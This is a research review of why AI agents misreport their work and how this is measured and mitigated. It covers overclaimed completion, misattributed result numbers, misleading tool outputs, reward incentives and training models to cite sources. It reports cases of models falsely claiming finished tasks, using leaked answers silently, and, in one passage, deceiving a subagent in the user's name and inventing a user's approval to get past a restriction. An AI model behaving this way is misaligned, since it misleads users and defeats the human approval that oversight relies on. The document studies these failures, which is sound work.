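Research papers that agents write contain dozens of small claims about what the agent did. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 published studies, and a language model judged whether each paper matched the agent's files. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed. In typical failures, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine.

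Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined individual numbers from 18 of these papers. Of 211 numbers presented as results, 158 matched a suitable entry in the agent's files and 53 did not. For 47 of those 53, the annotators found the same number elsewhere in the files, attached to a different experiment or quantity:

| What the paper reported | Where the number appeared in the files |
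|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the baseline it was meant to improve on |
| A multiplier of 1.57 | A line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly misattribute real numbers and seldom invent them. They estimate the share of misattributions at 81%, after adjusting for how they chose the sample.

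Their control gives a reason to doubt that the matching numbers were mix-ups. They changed the last digits of reported numbers to create values that were certainly wrong, then searched the files for those values. About 88% turned up somewhere, because the files contain so many numbers. If all 53 unsupported numbers had been invented and had the same chance of a match, about 47 would have appeared in the files by coincidence, and 47 did. The altered values were close to real results, so they may have matched more easily than a typical invention would. Still, the 1.57 in the last row of the table could well be a coincidence, while the baseline's score of 0.9992 is much more convincing as a mix-up.

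The study shows more convincingly that searching for a number in the files proves very little, since such a search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It approved 85 numbers, and the annotators agreed on 78 of them. But it also failed to approve most of the genuine results, so a number it doesn't approve may still be right.

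Misattribution and invention need different fixes. An agent that copies from the wrong row needs better-labelled results, while an agent that invents numbers needs to be stopped from writing any number without a source. Both errors mislead readers in the same way, because "our method scored 0.9992" implies that somebody ran the method and got that score.

### When the tool's report is misleading

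All of these studies check the agent's report against records they assume are correct, but sometimes the records mislead the agent. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. When a user asked for documents from 1920, the search tool fetched at most 20 and printed "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772. The agent could see neither the database nor the limit.

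Jeffries collected four such defects and wrote two versions of each tool output, one with the important fact missing and one that stated it clearly. The underlying search result was identical. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then answered questions from one version or the other, with 120 answers for each defect and version:

| What the original output left out | False claims, original wording | False claims, clear wording |
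|---|---|---|
| The search covered only part of a document | 100% | 8% |
| More results existed than the tool returned | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| A number identified a document, not a scanned page | 100% | 94% |

Jeffries chose cases known to cause trouble, so the table can't show how common such defects are. The clear versions also contained instructions, such as one not to tell the user that a word was absent from the document. The improvement may be due as much to these instructions as to adding the missing facts.

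Having a second model check the answer did not help when the tool output kept its original wording. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers, ten for each of the first three defects, and asked three models whether the tool output supported them. The models accepted the false answer in all 90 checks with the original wording and rejected it in all 90 with the clear wording. They saw only the tool output, and the original wording left out the fact that would have shown each answer to be false. In a further test with 46 false answers that agents had written, checkers rejected every one only when they were given the missing facts and asked whether the answer was correct, rather than whether it was supported.

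Who is responsible for a false claim depends on what caused it. When a word appeared only outside the part of the transcript that the tool had searched, the tool printed that it had searched the "FULL text" and that the agent "may tell the user" the word did not appear. An agent that passed this on accurately reported the tool's output, and the fault lay with whoever wrote the tool.

The search for documents from 1920 is less clear-cut. The message "Found 20 document(s)" suggests, but doesn't state, that there are only 20. Across the cases of this type, 46 of the 120 answers avoided a false claim, for example by writing that the search had found 20 documents. The other 74 gave a total for the whole archive. The agents that wrote those answers are partly to blame, since they could have worded them more carefully.

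The agent is mostly at fault for the errors with identification numbers. The user asked for the number of a scanned page, and the tool output contained only a document number. Even when the output labelled it as a document number, 113 of the 120 answers contained a false claim, usually that it was the number of a scan. Jeffries concludes that clearer wording isn't enough here and that the software should reject numbers of the wrong type. The company that runs the archive's assistant could prevent all of these errors, and it makes no difference to users which component produced a wrong answer.

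These cases also show a limit of transcripts, which record what a tool printed, and that may differ from what it did. Smyth and colleagues count a claim as an overclaim only if evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it, so an agent that repeated "Searched the FULL text" would not be overclaiming. That is a fair judgment of the agent, but the user would still wrongly believe that the full text was searched.

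Subagents create the same difficulty, because the main agent sees their reports but does not always see their work. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Agents can also mislead their subagents. In one case Anthropic describes, a subagent refused to post a code review without an order from the user. Claude Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and told it, in the user's name, that the user had personally written the review. The user had written only "post". In another case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user approving it.

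### Why developers report lower rates

Anthropic found these two cases by monitoring its own staff's use of the model. It reports that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in this general way in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Next to the rates from outside researchers, that number looks tiny, but the rates are shares of very different things:

| Source | What was counted | Out of | Rate |
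|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims of a complete review | Incomplete reviews | 52.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims of a complete review | All reviews | 35.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with an unfaithful claim | Work reports | 37.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Unfaithful claims | Checkable claims | 20.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Completion claims that the records contradict | Builders' final reports | 15% |
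| Anthropic | Ways around safety classifiers and similar restrictions | Monitored completions | Under 0.01% |

A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them before it writes a final report. If each OverclaimBench run had taken 100 completions, the 409 false reports would have been 0.36% of 114,000 completions, a hundredth of the rate per run.

The tasks also differ, since Anthropic's monitoring covers both routine and difficult requests, while Smyth and colleagues built long reviews that made agents more likely to skip files. Anthropic's figure counts attempts to get around restrictions, only some of which involved a false statement, so it isn't a rate of false reports.

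Automatic monitors also miss cases, especially when developers set them to raise few false alarms. Gurram's rule, for example, finds 66% of cases, and 96% of its alarms are correct, so the true number of cases would be about 1.45 times the number flagged (0.96 / 0.66). A correction of that size could explain only a small part of the difference between 0.01% and 36%.

Anthropic does test for false reports more directly. Its automated audit of simulated conversations scores models on false claims of completion, and Claude Mythos 5.1 did better than earlier models. Anthropic warns that the audit barely covers very long tasks or several agents working together, the conditions in which outside researchers found so many false reports. Anthropic also measured how often models, without telling the user, used an answer that had leaked into their coding environment. Mythos 5.1 did this much less often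 than Opus 5, but about as often as other earlier models.

Another of Anthropic's tests measures how often a model's summaries of code are dishonest. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs. A user who relied on the 4.6% would badly underestimate the risk when asking the same model to read a few hundred files.

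## Why models write as if they had looked

A model that describes an X-ray it was never given and an agent that claims to have read forty files both give false accounts of what they did, but the causes may differ. Models may imitate how people write about things they have read, training may reward text that seems well sourced or complete, and models may have poor information about where their claims come from.

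All three explanations can be true, partly because developers train models in stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, and imitation would begin here. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model with example answers, ratings and tests, and rewards would act at this stage. Poor self-knowledge would make errors from both stages harder to avoid.

### Imitating people who had read the report

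A journalist who writes "the report states" usually has the report in front of them, but the published article doesn't include it. A model trained on such articles learns which subjects and styles call for the phrase, but nothing in the text shows that the journalist had to read the report first.

If imitation is the cause, how often a model uses phrases that imply it has read a document should depend mainly on the kind of text it is writing, and much less on whether it has the document. Models should use these phrases after pretraining alone. They should also falsely claim to have looked more often when something in the prompt suggests that a document or photo is present.

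Some earlier results fit these predictions. Consumer chat apps described missing images more often when Asadi and colleagues added the false line "Number of attachments: 1". In Gurram's study, models requested a weather forecast and immediately wrote an answer containing a forecast, much as a record of a successful request would continue. But these models had also been post-trained, so the results can't show that imitation alone was responsible.

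*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, 2023) offers indirect support. It inserted 50 expressions, such as "I'm sure it's", "I think it's" and "Wikipedia says it's", into questions for language models. Accuracy varied by more than 80% depending on the expression. Phrases that named a source improved accuracy. Accuracy was 7% lower with expressions of high certainty than with expressions of low certainty.

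That last result is odd if models treat "I'm sure" as a sign of knowledge. Zhou found a possible reason in a popular pretraining dataset. In its text from question-and-answer websites, expressions of certainty tended to occur in the questions and expressions of uncertainty in the answers. The models may have responded to where such phrases usually appear rather than to what they mean.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested how wording affects whether models accept a false statement, such as that London is the capital of France. The study gave 18 models about 66,000 such statements in 19 styles. Models were more likely to accept a statement attributed to an authority such as the World Factbook, and less likely to accept one that began "My brother believes". So models respond fairly sensibly to differences between sources. But in both studies the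 models were reading evidential phrases written by others. A model that judges sources well when reading could still name a source it never received when writing.

The Turkish experiment by Karakaş and Şimşek comes closer, because the models had to write the evidential ending themselves. The information always came from somebody else, yet Gemma-3-27B used the "witnessed" ending in 98.5% of its usable completions when the source was trusted and 88.9% when it was distrusted. People used it in 67.7% and 51.8% of their completions that had either evidential ending.

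This looks like a model claiming to have witnessed far more than people do, but the experiment's settings could explain part of the gap. The researchers set the *temperature*, which controls how strongly the software favours likely words, to 0.1. At that setting, the software raises each probability to the tenth power and then rescales the results. If a model prefers the "witnessed" form by 60% to 40%, it will write that form with probability

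0.6¹⁰ / (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 0.98.

By the same calculation, a model whose underlying preferences matched people's would use the "witnessed" form in more than 99% of completions with trusted sources, but in only about 67% with distrusted ones. The setting could therefore explain Gemma's figure with trusted sources, but not its 88.9% with distrusted ones. Another model, Orbita, used the "witnessed" form more often with distrusted sources than with trusted ones, the reverse of what people did.

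Researchers could test imitation directly by taking a model that has had only pretraining and counting how often it writes "the report states" with and without the report in its context. They could also train small models on text in which the phrase appears only next to the document, and see whether the false claims disappear. None of these three studies ran either experiment, so the case for imitation still rests mostly on what is known about pretraining.

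### When guessing scores better than abstaining

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes the false content that models produce to the way developers train and test them. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

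Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but on most tests a model scores higher by guessing. Suppose a test asks how many visits the public library had in 2025, and a model assigns a 30% probability to 41,000. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining.

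Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.)

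| Response | Average score, right or wrong only | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| An answer with a 30% chance of being right | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 |
| An answer with a 90% chance of being right | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score that reply below an answer with some invented details. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

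This argument explains why a model guesses, but not why it would present a guess as something it read. Suppose two models have no report. One answers "I have no report, but I think it was 41,000" and the other answers "The report gives 41,000". A grader who checks only the number gives both the same mark, so the scoring neither rewards nor discourages the false claim to have read the report. Similarly, rewarding correct answers left citation faithfulness roughly unchanged in most of Khan and Bhuyan's comparisons.

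The proposed penalty wouldn't help. A model that is 95% sure of 41,000 from memory should answer under the new rules, and it gets full marks whether or not it pretends to have the report. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse only what a model says, leaving aside the subtler ways wording conveys meaning.

Their account of pretraining doesn't fully apply here either. It assumes for simplicity that the training text contains no errors, and shows that models would make errors even then. But "I read the report" can be true when a journalist writes it and false when a model repeats it. Imitating even perfectly honest text can therefore teach a model to make false claims about what it has read or checked.

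For a false evidential claim to score better than an honest guess, graders must prefer how it sounds. Let b be the extra reward for sounding well sourced, d the chance that the grader discovers the false claim, and k the penalty if so. The false claim pays on average if

b > d × k.

If a false claim to have read or checked a source earns 0.05 extra points and getting caught loses 1 point, the grader has to catch more than 5% of these claims for them to lower the expected reward. A grader who sees only the reply may catch none, and then even a tiny preference for text that sounds sourced rewards false claims.

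### Do readers reward citations?

Developers often train models on comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. If the people or models choosing prefer answers with citations but don't check the sources, this training would favour citations whether or not they support the answer's claims.

*Search Arena* (2025), a study in which users compared answers from AI search tools, found that answers with more citations tended to get more votes. The estimated effect was nearly the same for citations that supported the claim (0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

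Researchers seem less easily swayed by the number of citations. *SciArena* (2025) collected their votes comparing answers about scientific literature, and found a much weaker preference for long lists of citations and a clear preference for correctly attributed ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, allowing for differences in the answers' length and content. When an answer's lead in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in the variety of its sources raised the chance by 1.8 points.

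*OmniScientist* (2025) reports the opposite for literature reviews. Answers with more citations got better scores, and in one case the number of citations almost decided the vote. Answers that cited a few important works and discussed them properly often did worse. The results may disagree because the voters differed, or because Hou and colleagues separated the effect of citations from other features of the answers.

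Hou and colleagues also asked four language models to judge the same pairs. Unlike the researchers, the models couldn't open the sources. With these judges, a greater variety of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points, about three or four times the effect on people. A varied list of sources is easy to produce if nobody looks them up, so training on such judgments could well encourage decorative citations. But the one model that its developers had trained specifically to judge answers penalised a higher number of citations by 12.8 points, far more than people did.

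In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with no citations, one or five, and some groups saw links chosen at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations did not increase trust more than one. They hovered over the links to check them in only 193 of 1,976 answers.

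The abstract also reports that random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. The only direct comparison with uncited answers covers random citations that people had checked, and the difference was not significant (7.55 against 7.73). People who check are probably already more suspicious, so we can infer little from this about the other 90% of answers.

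The result for valid citations is more relevant to false claims of having read or checked something. ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and software then searched the web for pages to attach as citations. The citations had no influence on the answers, but they made people trust the answers more.

Real conversations don't show that such wording makes users less careful. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Their software found appeals to research, reports or experts in 31.9% of the answers, but a written web address in only 1.33%. In a small check, about two thirds of the appeals it found were correctly identified, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%.

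Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. Both reactions were more common after answers that appealed to an authority, but they should have been less common if the wording had made users less critical. However, the study can't rule out that people get such answers more often when they ask about disputed topics. It also doesn't show how many of the appeals were false, since a model can truthfully write "research suggests" from memory.

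Together, these studies support the reward explanation when the judgments come from ordinary users or from model judges that can't open sources, but much less when they come from experts who can. How much it explains in a particular model therefore depends on whose judgments its developers used.

### Grading work that nobody can see

An agent's final report is harder to grade than a short answer because the grader can't see much of the work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models often stopped early but wrote that they had finished. Their reports listed everything they had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and left out or played down what they had skipped.

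Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it mainly to reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. The models usually skipped the trickier parts, where they were more likely to fail. That makes sense if graders mark down visible failures but overlook missing sections, because an agent then scores better by skipping a section and not mentioning it.

This is a personal account of unusually demanding work, not a measurement. Greenblatt also noticed that Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context. The model may have learned to avoid reaching that limit, which would explain why it stopped but not why its output described the work as finished.

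A poor grader can reward an invented observation. Most of Gemini 2.0 Flash's runs passed under the crude automatic score in Gurram's study, although very few were correct. A developer who trained a model on that score would have rewarded it for making up tool results. Anthropic's example of the invented cube-folding analysis occurred during training. If the model's guess was right, a grader who saw only the reply had no reason to mark it down.

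Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, turn this difficulty into a proof. They imagine a user asking what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. The study may exist, in which case a plausible answer may be right, or it may not, in which case the model should abstain. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Checking whether the study exists costs more than the grader can afford.
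2. The grader therefore sees the same question and answer in both cases.
3. The grader gives the same reward in both cases.
4. Training changes the model in the same way in both cases, so it can't learn to answer in one and abstain in the other.

The proof depends heavily on how hard checking is. It may apply to obscure references, but it doesn't explain why models describe missing files, because a developer with the transcript can easily see that the user attached no file. The proof also considers only cases that are hard to check, while a real model might learn from easily checked cases and behave better in the hard ones. Mason and Anand limit their claims to checks during ordinary use, when time and money are short.

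### Source monitoring in people and models

People also make mistakes about where their knowledge came from. Someone may credit a newspaper with a story that a friend told them, or remember locking a door when they only thought about it. Psychologists use the term *source monitoring* for working out where a memory came from.

The psychologist Marcia Johnson and colleagues proposed that memories don't come with a label for their source, and that people infer the source from what the memory is like. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and details of time and place, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. People can therefore mistake a very vivid fantasy for a memory of a real event.

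Language models face a similar problem when they produce a figure that could have come from the context or from their weights. But unlike a person, who can't go back to a past event to check it, a model can process its context again for every word it writes, so it doesn't have to remember whether the user attached a report. A person may also remember the occasion of reading something. Pretraining adjusts the same weights for every document and has no obvious equivalent of such a memory.

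If models had no information about where an answer came from, their internal activity should look the same whether it came from memory or the context. Researchers test this with *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict some fact about a model from its internal activity.

### Telling memory from context

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) set up cases in which a model had only one place to get its answer. They chose names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether the model could supply each name without the passage. They deleted the names it could supply, so that it had to recall them, and left in the others, so that it had to read them. The model then completed a sentence that called for the name, and a probe predicted whether the model had to recall the name or read it.

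The best probes reached an F1 score of 0.96 on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. F1 combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often its detections are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so most of the information came from the models' internal activity. Without further training, the probes were between 92% and 99.6% accurate on two other sets of questions.

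The design leaves some doubt about what the probes detected. The passage always contained the name when the model had to read it and never when the model had to recall it, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the model was about to repeat an earlier word. To test this, Brink and colleagues put the right answer into an unrelated passage for questions that a model could answer from memory. One probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.541, which is close to chance. However, the models may sometimes have copied the answer from the unrelated passage, in which case the probe's classification was correct and the expected label was wrong.

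When the passage was deliberately irrelevant and didn't contain the answer, the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory, so it was detecting more than the presence of a passage. Overall, the experiments are good evidence that small models contain information about whether an answer came from memory or context, though some of that information may only be about repeated words.

### Probing for answers that ignore the image

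A model that has an image may still answer without using it. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in two open models. They asked each question with and without its image, in five slightly different wordings. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if it agreed with the answer given without the image and used similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model objected to the missing image.

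The table shows how often classifiers predicted the right label across three benchmarks, where guessing would be right half the time. The classifiers learned from pairs of answers about the same image, one with each label, so that they couldn't predict the label from the subject of the question.

| What the classifier received | Ovis2.5 (2 billion parameters) | Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
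| The text of the answer | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Internal activity with the image | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| The change in activity when the image is removed | 91.8% | 77.4% |

The impressive figures in the last row require a second run without the image, which a model doesn't have while writing an answer. The labels also came from comparing runs with and without the image, so this probe may partly be recovering that comparison. The middle row is a fairer guide to what the model could detect about itself, and its signal is modest.

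The labels are also uncertain. If a model examines an X-ray and reaches the same answer it would have guessed without it, the method still labels that answer mirage-like.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In some, the model answers from the wording of the question without using visual information. In others, it forms something like a false image internally and answers as if it had seen it. They base this on differences between benchmarks. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of medical-scan questions whose wording gives little help with the answer.

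False internal images, if they exist, would be the closest match to a vivid fantasy mistaken for a memory. A model that checked its own activity might wrongly conclude that it had seen a picture. But Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a hypothesis, and they did not alter the supposed false images to see whether the answers changed.

### Asking models how sure they are

Mason and Anand compared models' stated confidence with the confidence indicated by their word probabilities. They asked 200 questions of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half the questions had known answers, and half were about things nobody could know, such as invented people, diseases and publications.

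The models reported higher confidence when they were making things up. Their confidence ratings identified correct answers with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is chance. Reversing the ratings would give an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.72 on these questions, but there is no reason to expect the reversal to work elsewhere.

*Entropy* was a better signal, with an AUROC of 0.757. It measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words, so it is low when one word is almost certain and high when many are plausible. If a reviewer could check 30% of the answers, choosing them by entropy raised the final accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%, while choosing them by length raised it to 87.6%.

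Entropy was misleading for citations. The models produced invented references with lower entropy than real ones, probably because a plausible name and year are easier to generate than a particular author and title. Entropy also measures only how certain a model is of the next word, which doesn't show where the word came from. A model can have very low entropy whether it is copying the figure 41,000 from a report or has memorised it.

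### Can a model use what a probe can read?

A successful probe shows that some information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. Researchers train the probe to pick out the relevant pattern by supplying the correct labels, but the parts of the model that determine whether it writes "the report gives" or "I recall" may never respond to that pattern.

Researchers would have to strengthen or weaken the pattern to find out whether it affects the model's account of its source. In a similar experiment on citations, Van Dort and Heuss restored most missing ones by strengthening certain components, but those components seemed to respond to matching names. Brink and colleagues mention such interventions only as possible future work.

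Word order adds another difficulty. In "The report gives 41,000", the model names the source before it writes the figure. Brink and colleagues' probes read the model's activity when it began its answer or finished the name. By the time a similar signal appeared for 41,000, the model would already have written "The report gives". It might prepare the figure in advance, or it could put the source at the end of the sentence, but English usually puts the source first.

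Agents' reports suggest that models sometimes leave out information they can use. Greenblatt found that a model that had just claimed to be finished would typically admit it wasn't if asked whether it had completed the full instructions. The model had the transcript both times, so missing information probably doesn't explain the first report. But the question itself may have prompted a "no". A proper test would also ask agents that had finished, and count how many wrongly said they hadn't.

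Training can also teach a model to use information about its input when it writes, as support completion did when it taught image models to reject blank pictures. A model that ignores such information may do so just because its training didn't require it to use it.

### Which explanation fits which failure

The three explanations fit some failures much better than others.

| Failure | Best explanation | Why |
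|---|---|---|
| Invented references | Imitation | The format is easy to learn, while the details of a particular paper are not. |
| Results from tools that never ran | Imitation | In an ordinary record, a result follows a request. |
| Descriptions of missing images | Imitation, strengthened by reward | Prompts that suggest an image increase them, and many tests demand an answer. |
| Citations to sources the model didn't use | Poor self-knowledge | Memory and source often agree, so the text gives no clue. |
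| False claims to have finished a task | Reward | Graders notice a visible failure more easily than an omission. |

Poor self-knowledge is a weak explanation for claims about missing files, since the model's context is enough to show that there is no file. It is a much more convincing explanation when the context contains the library's report and the model also learned the figure in training. Even a model trained to be careful about its sources might then be unable to tell whether it took the figure from the report or from training.

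The last row of the table is the least certain, because imitation could produce the same reports. People usually write a work report after finishing the work, so a model that copied them would also tend to describe finished work. If reward is responsible, false claims of completion should become more common as a model practises on tasks with careless graders, and less common if the graders check the transcript. If imitation is responsible, the claims should appear before that practice begins.

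## Training models to mark what is grounded and what is inferred

A model that writes "the report gives" whether or not it has the report could in principle learn to state where each claim came from, as Tariana grammar requires speakers to do. Developers have trained models to quote documents, to name the training data behind an answer and to report their own shortcuts, which are all close to marking each claim with its source but not quite the same.

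### What a mark has to do

Suppose a user attaches the public library's annual report and asks why visits fell. A model might answer:

> Visits fell from 47,000 in 2024 to 41,000 in 2025. The library closed for "eleven weeks of essential roof repairs". Libraries often lose some regular visitors after a long closure. The repairs probably account for the whole fall.

With marks, the same answer could read:

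> Visits fell from 47,000 in 2024 to 41,000 in 2025 (paraphrased from the report, page 2). The library closed for "eleven weeks of essential roof repairs" (quoted from the report, page 5). Libraries often lose some regular visitors after a long closure (from memory, not checked). The repairs probably account for the whole fall (inferred, because eleven weeks is 21% of a year and visits fell by 13%).

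A reader can now search page 5 for the quotation, compare the figures with page 2 and look up the general claim about libraries elsewhere. The reader can also question the inference, since the library may have closed in its busiest months. Under the definitions used so far, quoted and paraphrased claims are grounded, while remembered and reasoned claims are inferred. Marking remembered claims differently from reasoned ones still helps, because a reader can follow the reasoning on the page but can't inspect the model's memory.

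A mark has to match where the claim came from. If the model recalled the figure 41,000 from training, "paraphrased from the report" is false, even though page 2 supports the figure. Each mark also has to apply to a single claim. A note that the answer draws on "the attached report and general knowledge" would be true of this paragraph but wouldn't help anyone decide which sentence to check.

Readers also need to understand the mark. They may take "from memory" to mean "probably wrong", although a model's confidence can be higher for a capital city recalled from training than for a figure in a badly scanned report.

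A mark that appears on everything is only decoration. One way to measure how informative "from the report" is would be the ratio

P(mark | claim came from the report) / P(mark | claim came from memory).

A ratio of 1 means the mark gives the reader no information. The ratio for ordinary citations can be close to 1. In the substitution experiments by Abbas and colleagues, it was 96% to 100%, or 0.96, for Qwen2.5-7B.

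### Training models to cite and quote

An early attempt was GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained it in four steps:

1. Google Search supplied documents, and the model wrote an answer followed by a document's title and a quotation from it.
2. Human raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. They also chose the better of two answers.
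3. The researchers trained the model on answers that passed both tests, and trained a second model to predict the raters' choices.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted GopherCite to score well with the second model.

Raters found the model's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. When the model declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, those figures rose to 90% and 80%.

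GopherCite wrote its answer before its quotation. The documents were in its context throughout, so the quoted passage may have shaped the answer, but the training didn't require this. A model could earn full marks by settling on an answer first and then finding a quotation to support it. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to guarantee that the quotation was the reason for the claim.

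*Verifiable by Design* (2024) trains a model to quote from its weights, without giving it documents. Its method, Quote-Tuning, samples several answers from the model, ranks them by how much they quote from a trusted collection such as Wikipedia, and trains the model to produce answers like those that quote more. A reader can then search Wikipedia for the same words. But the model has not searched Wikipedia itself, so if it introduced an accurate quotation with "I looked this up on Wikipedia", that claim would be false.

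Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward citations for their influence on the model. Let C be the full context, r a statement the model has written and E the sentences it cites. The reward has two parts:

necessity = log P(r | C) − log P(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log P(r | E alone) − log P(r | C).

Necessity is high if the model becomes much less likely to write the statement when the software removes the cited sentences. Sufficiency is high if those sentences are enough without the rest. When the two are added, log P(r | C) cancels, which leaves

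reward = log P(r | E alone) − log P(r | C without E).

The table gives invented probabilities for the statement that the library had 41,000 visits, using natural logarithms.

| Citation | Full context | Without cited text | Cited text alone | Necessity | Sufficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.39 | −0.29 | 1.10 |
| Page of opening hours | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | −2.08 | −2.08 |
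| Annual report, but the model has memorised the figure | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |

The reward clearly favours the annual report over the opening hours. It is less helpful in the last row, where the report hardly affects the model's answer. If the model would give the figure with probability 0.75 without any documents, leaving out the citation would earn log 0.75 − log 0.80, or −0.06. Citing the report earns 0.06, so training would still favour the citation. In general, a citation earns more than no citation whenever the cited text makes the statement even slightly more likely, both alone and alongside the other documents. The method is therefore good for teaching a model to choose between sources, but poor for teaching it to indicate that it didn't need one.

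Chuang and colleagues sampled up to ten alternative citations for each statement, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to prefer it to the original. They left the statements unchanged. The improved citations tended to be longer, so the researchers padded shorter originals with random nearby sentences to keep the model from simply learning to cite more.

The starting model had 8 billion parameters and was already trained to cite. Its average citation F1, which combines recall and precision, rose from 73.8 to 77.9. Choosing the best of several citations again when answering raised it to 79.1. A second model, trained without any human-written citations, reached 71.5 by the same methods.

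GPT-4o graded these citations by whether the cited sentences supported the statements, whereas the training had rewarded influence. The improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the model became better at reporting where its claims came from, especially since Abbas and colleagues found that rewards of this kind only weakly distinguish what a model draws from memory from what it draws from context.

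### Learning sources during training

After pretraining, a model normally has no record of which document it learned something from. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by continuing a model's pretraining on documents with titles, so that it could later cite those titles without searching.

The simplest version, *passive indexing*, adds the title to the end of each document. *Active indexing* also adds machine-written exercises. In some, the model gets a document's title and must answer questions about its facts, while in others it gets facts from several documents and must cite the right titles. When the trained model writes a citation, the software allows only titles that exist in the collection.

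The table shows citation precision for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent.

| Questions about | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| General web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Invented documents | 2.4 | 24.4 |

Even with active indexing, about two thirds or more of the citations were wrong. The true error rate for scientific papers may be somewhat lower, because the test accepted only one reference document per question. Knowing the facts doesn't by itself help a model much in citing sources correctly. GPT-4.1's answers about scientific papers scored 93% for accuracy, but none of its citations was right.

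A model can also memorise titles without being able to use them. In a test with invented documents, repeating the training data raised a passively indexed model's accuracy at naming the right title from 27.0% to 74.6% when it was given the full text. When it was given only a question and its own answer, its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. The actively indexed model scored 95.2% on the first task and 54.2% on the second.

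The invented documents provide the best evidence about provenance. They were written after the model's original training, so it could only have learned their contents from the added documents and exercises. If the model answers a question about them and cites the correct title, that title is probably the actual source of the answer. With a well-known fact, the model may cite a Wikipedia article that contains the fact but have learned it from many other pages.

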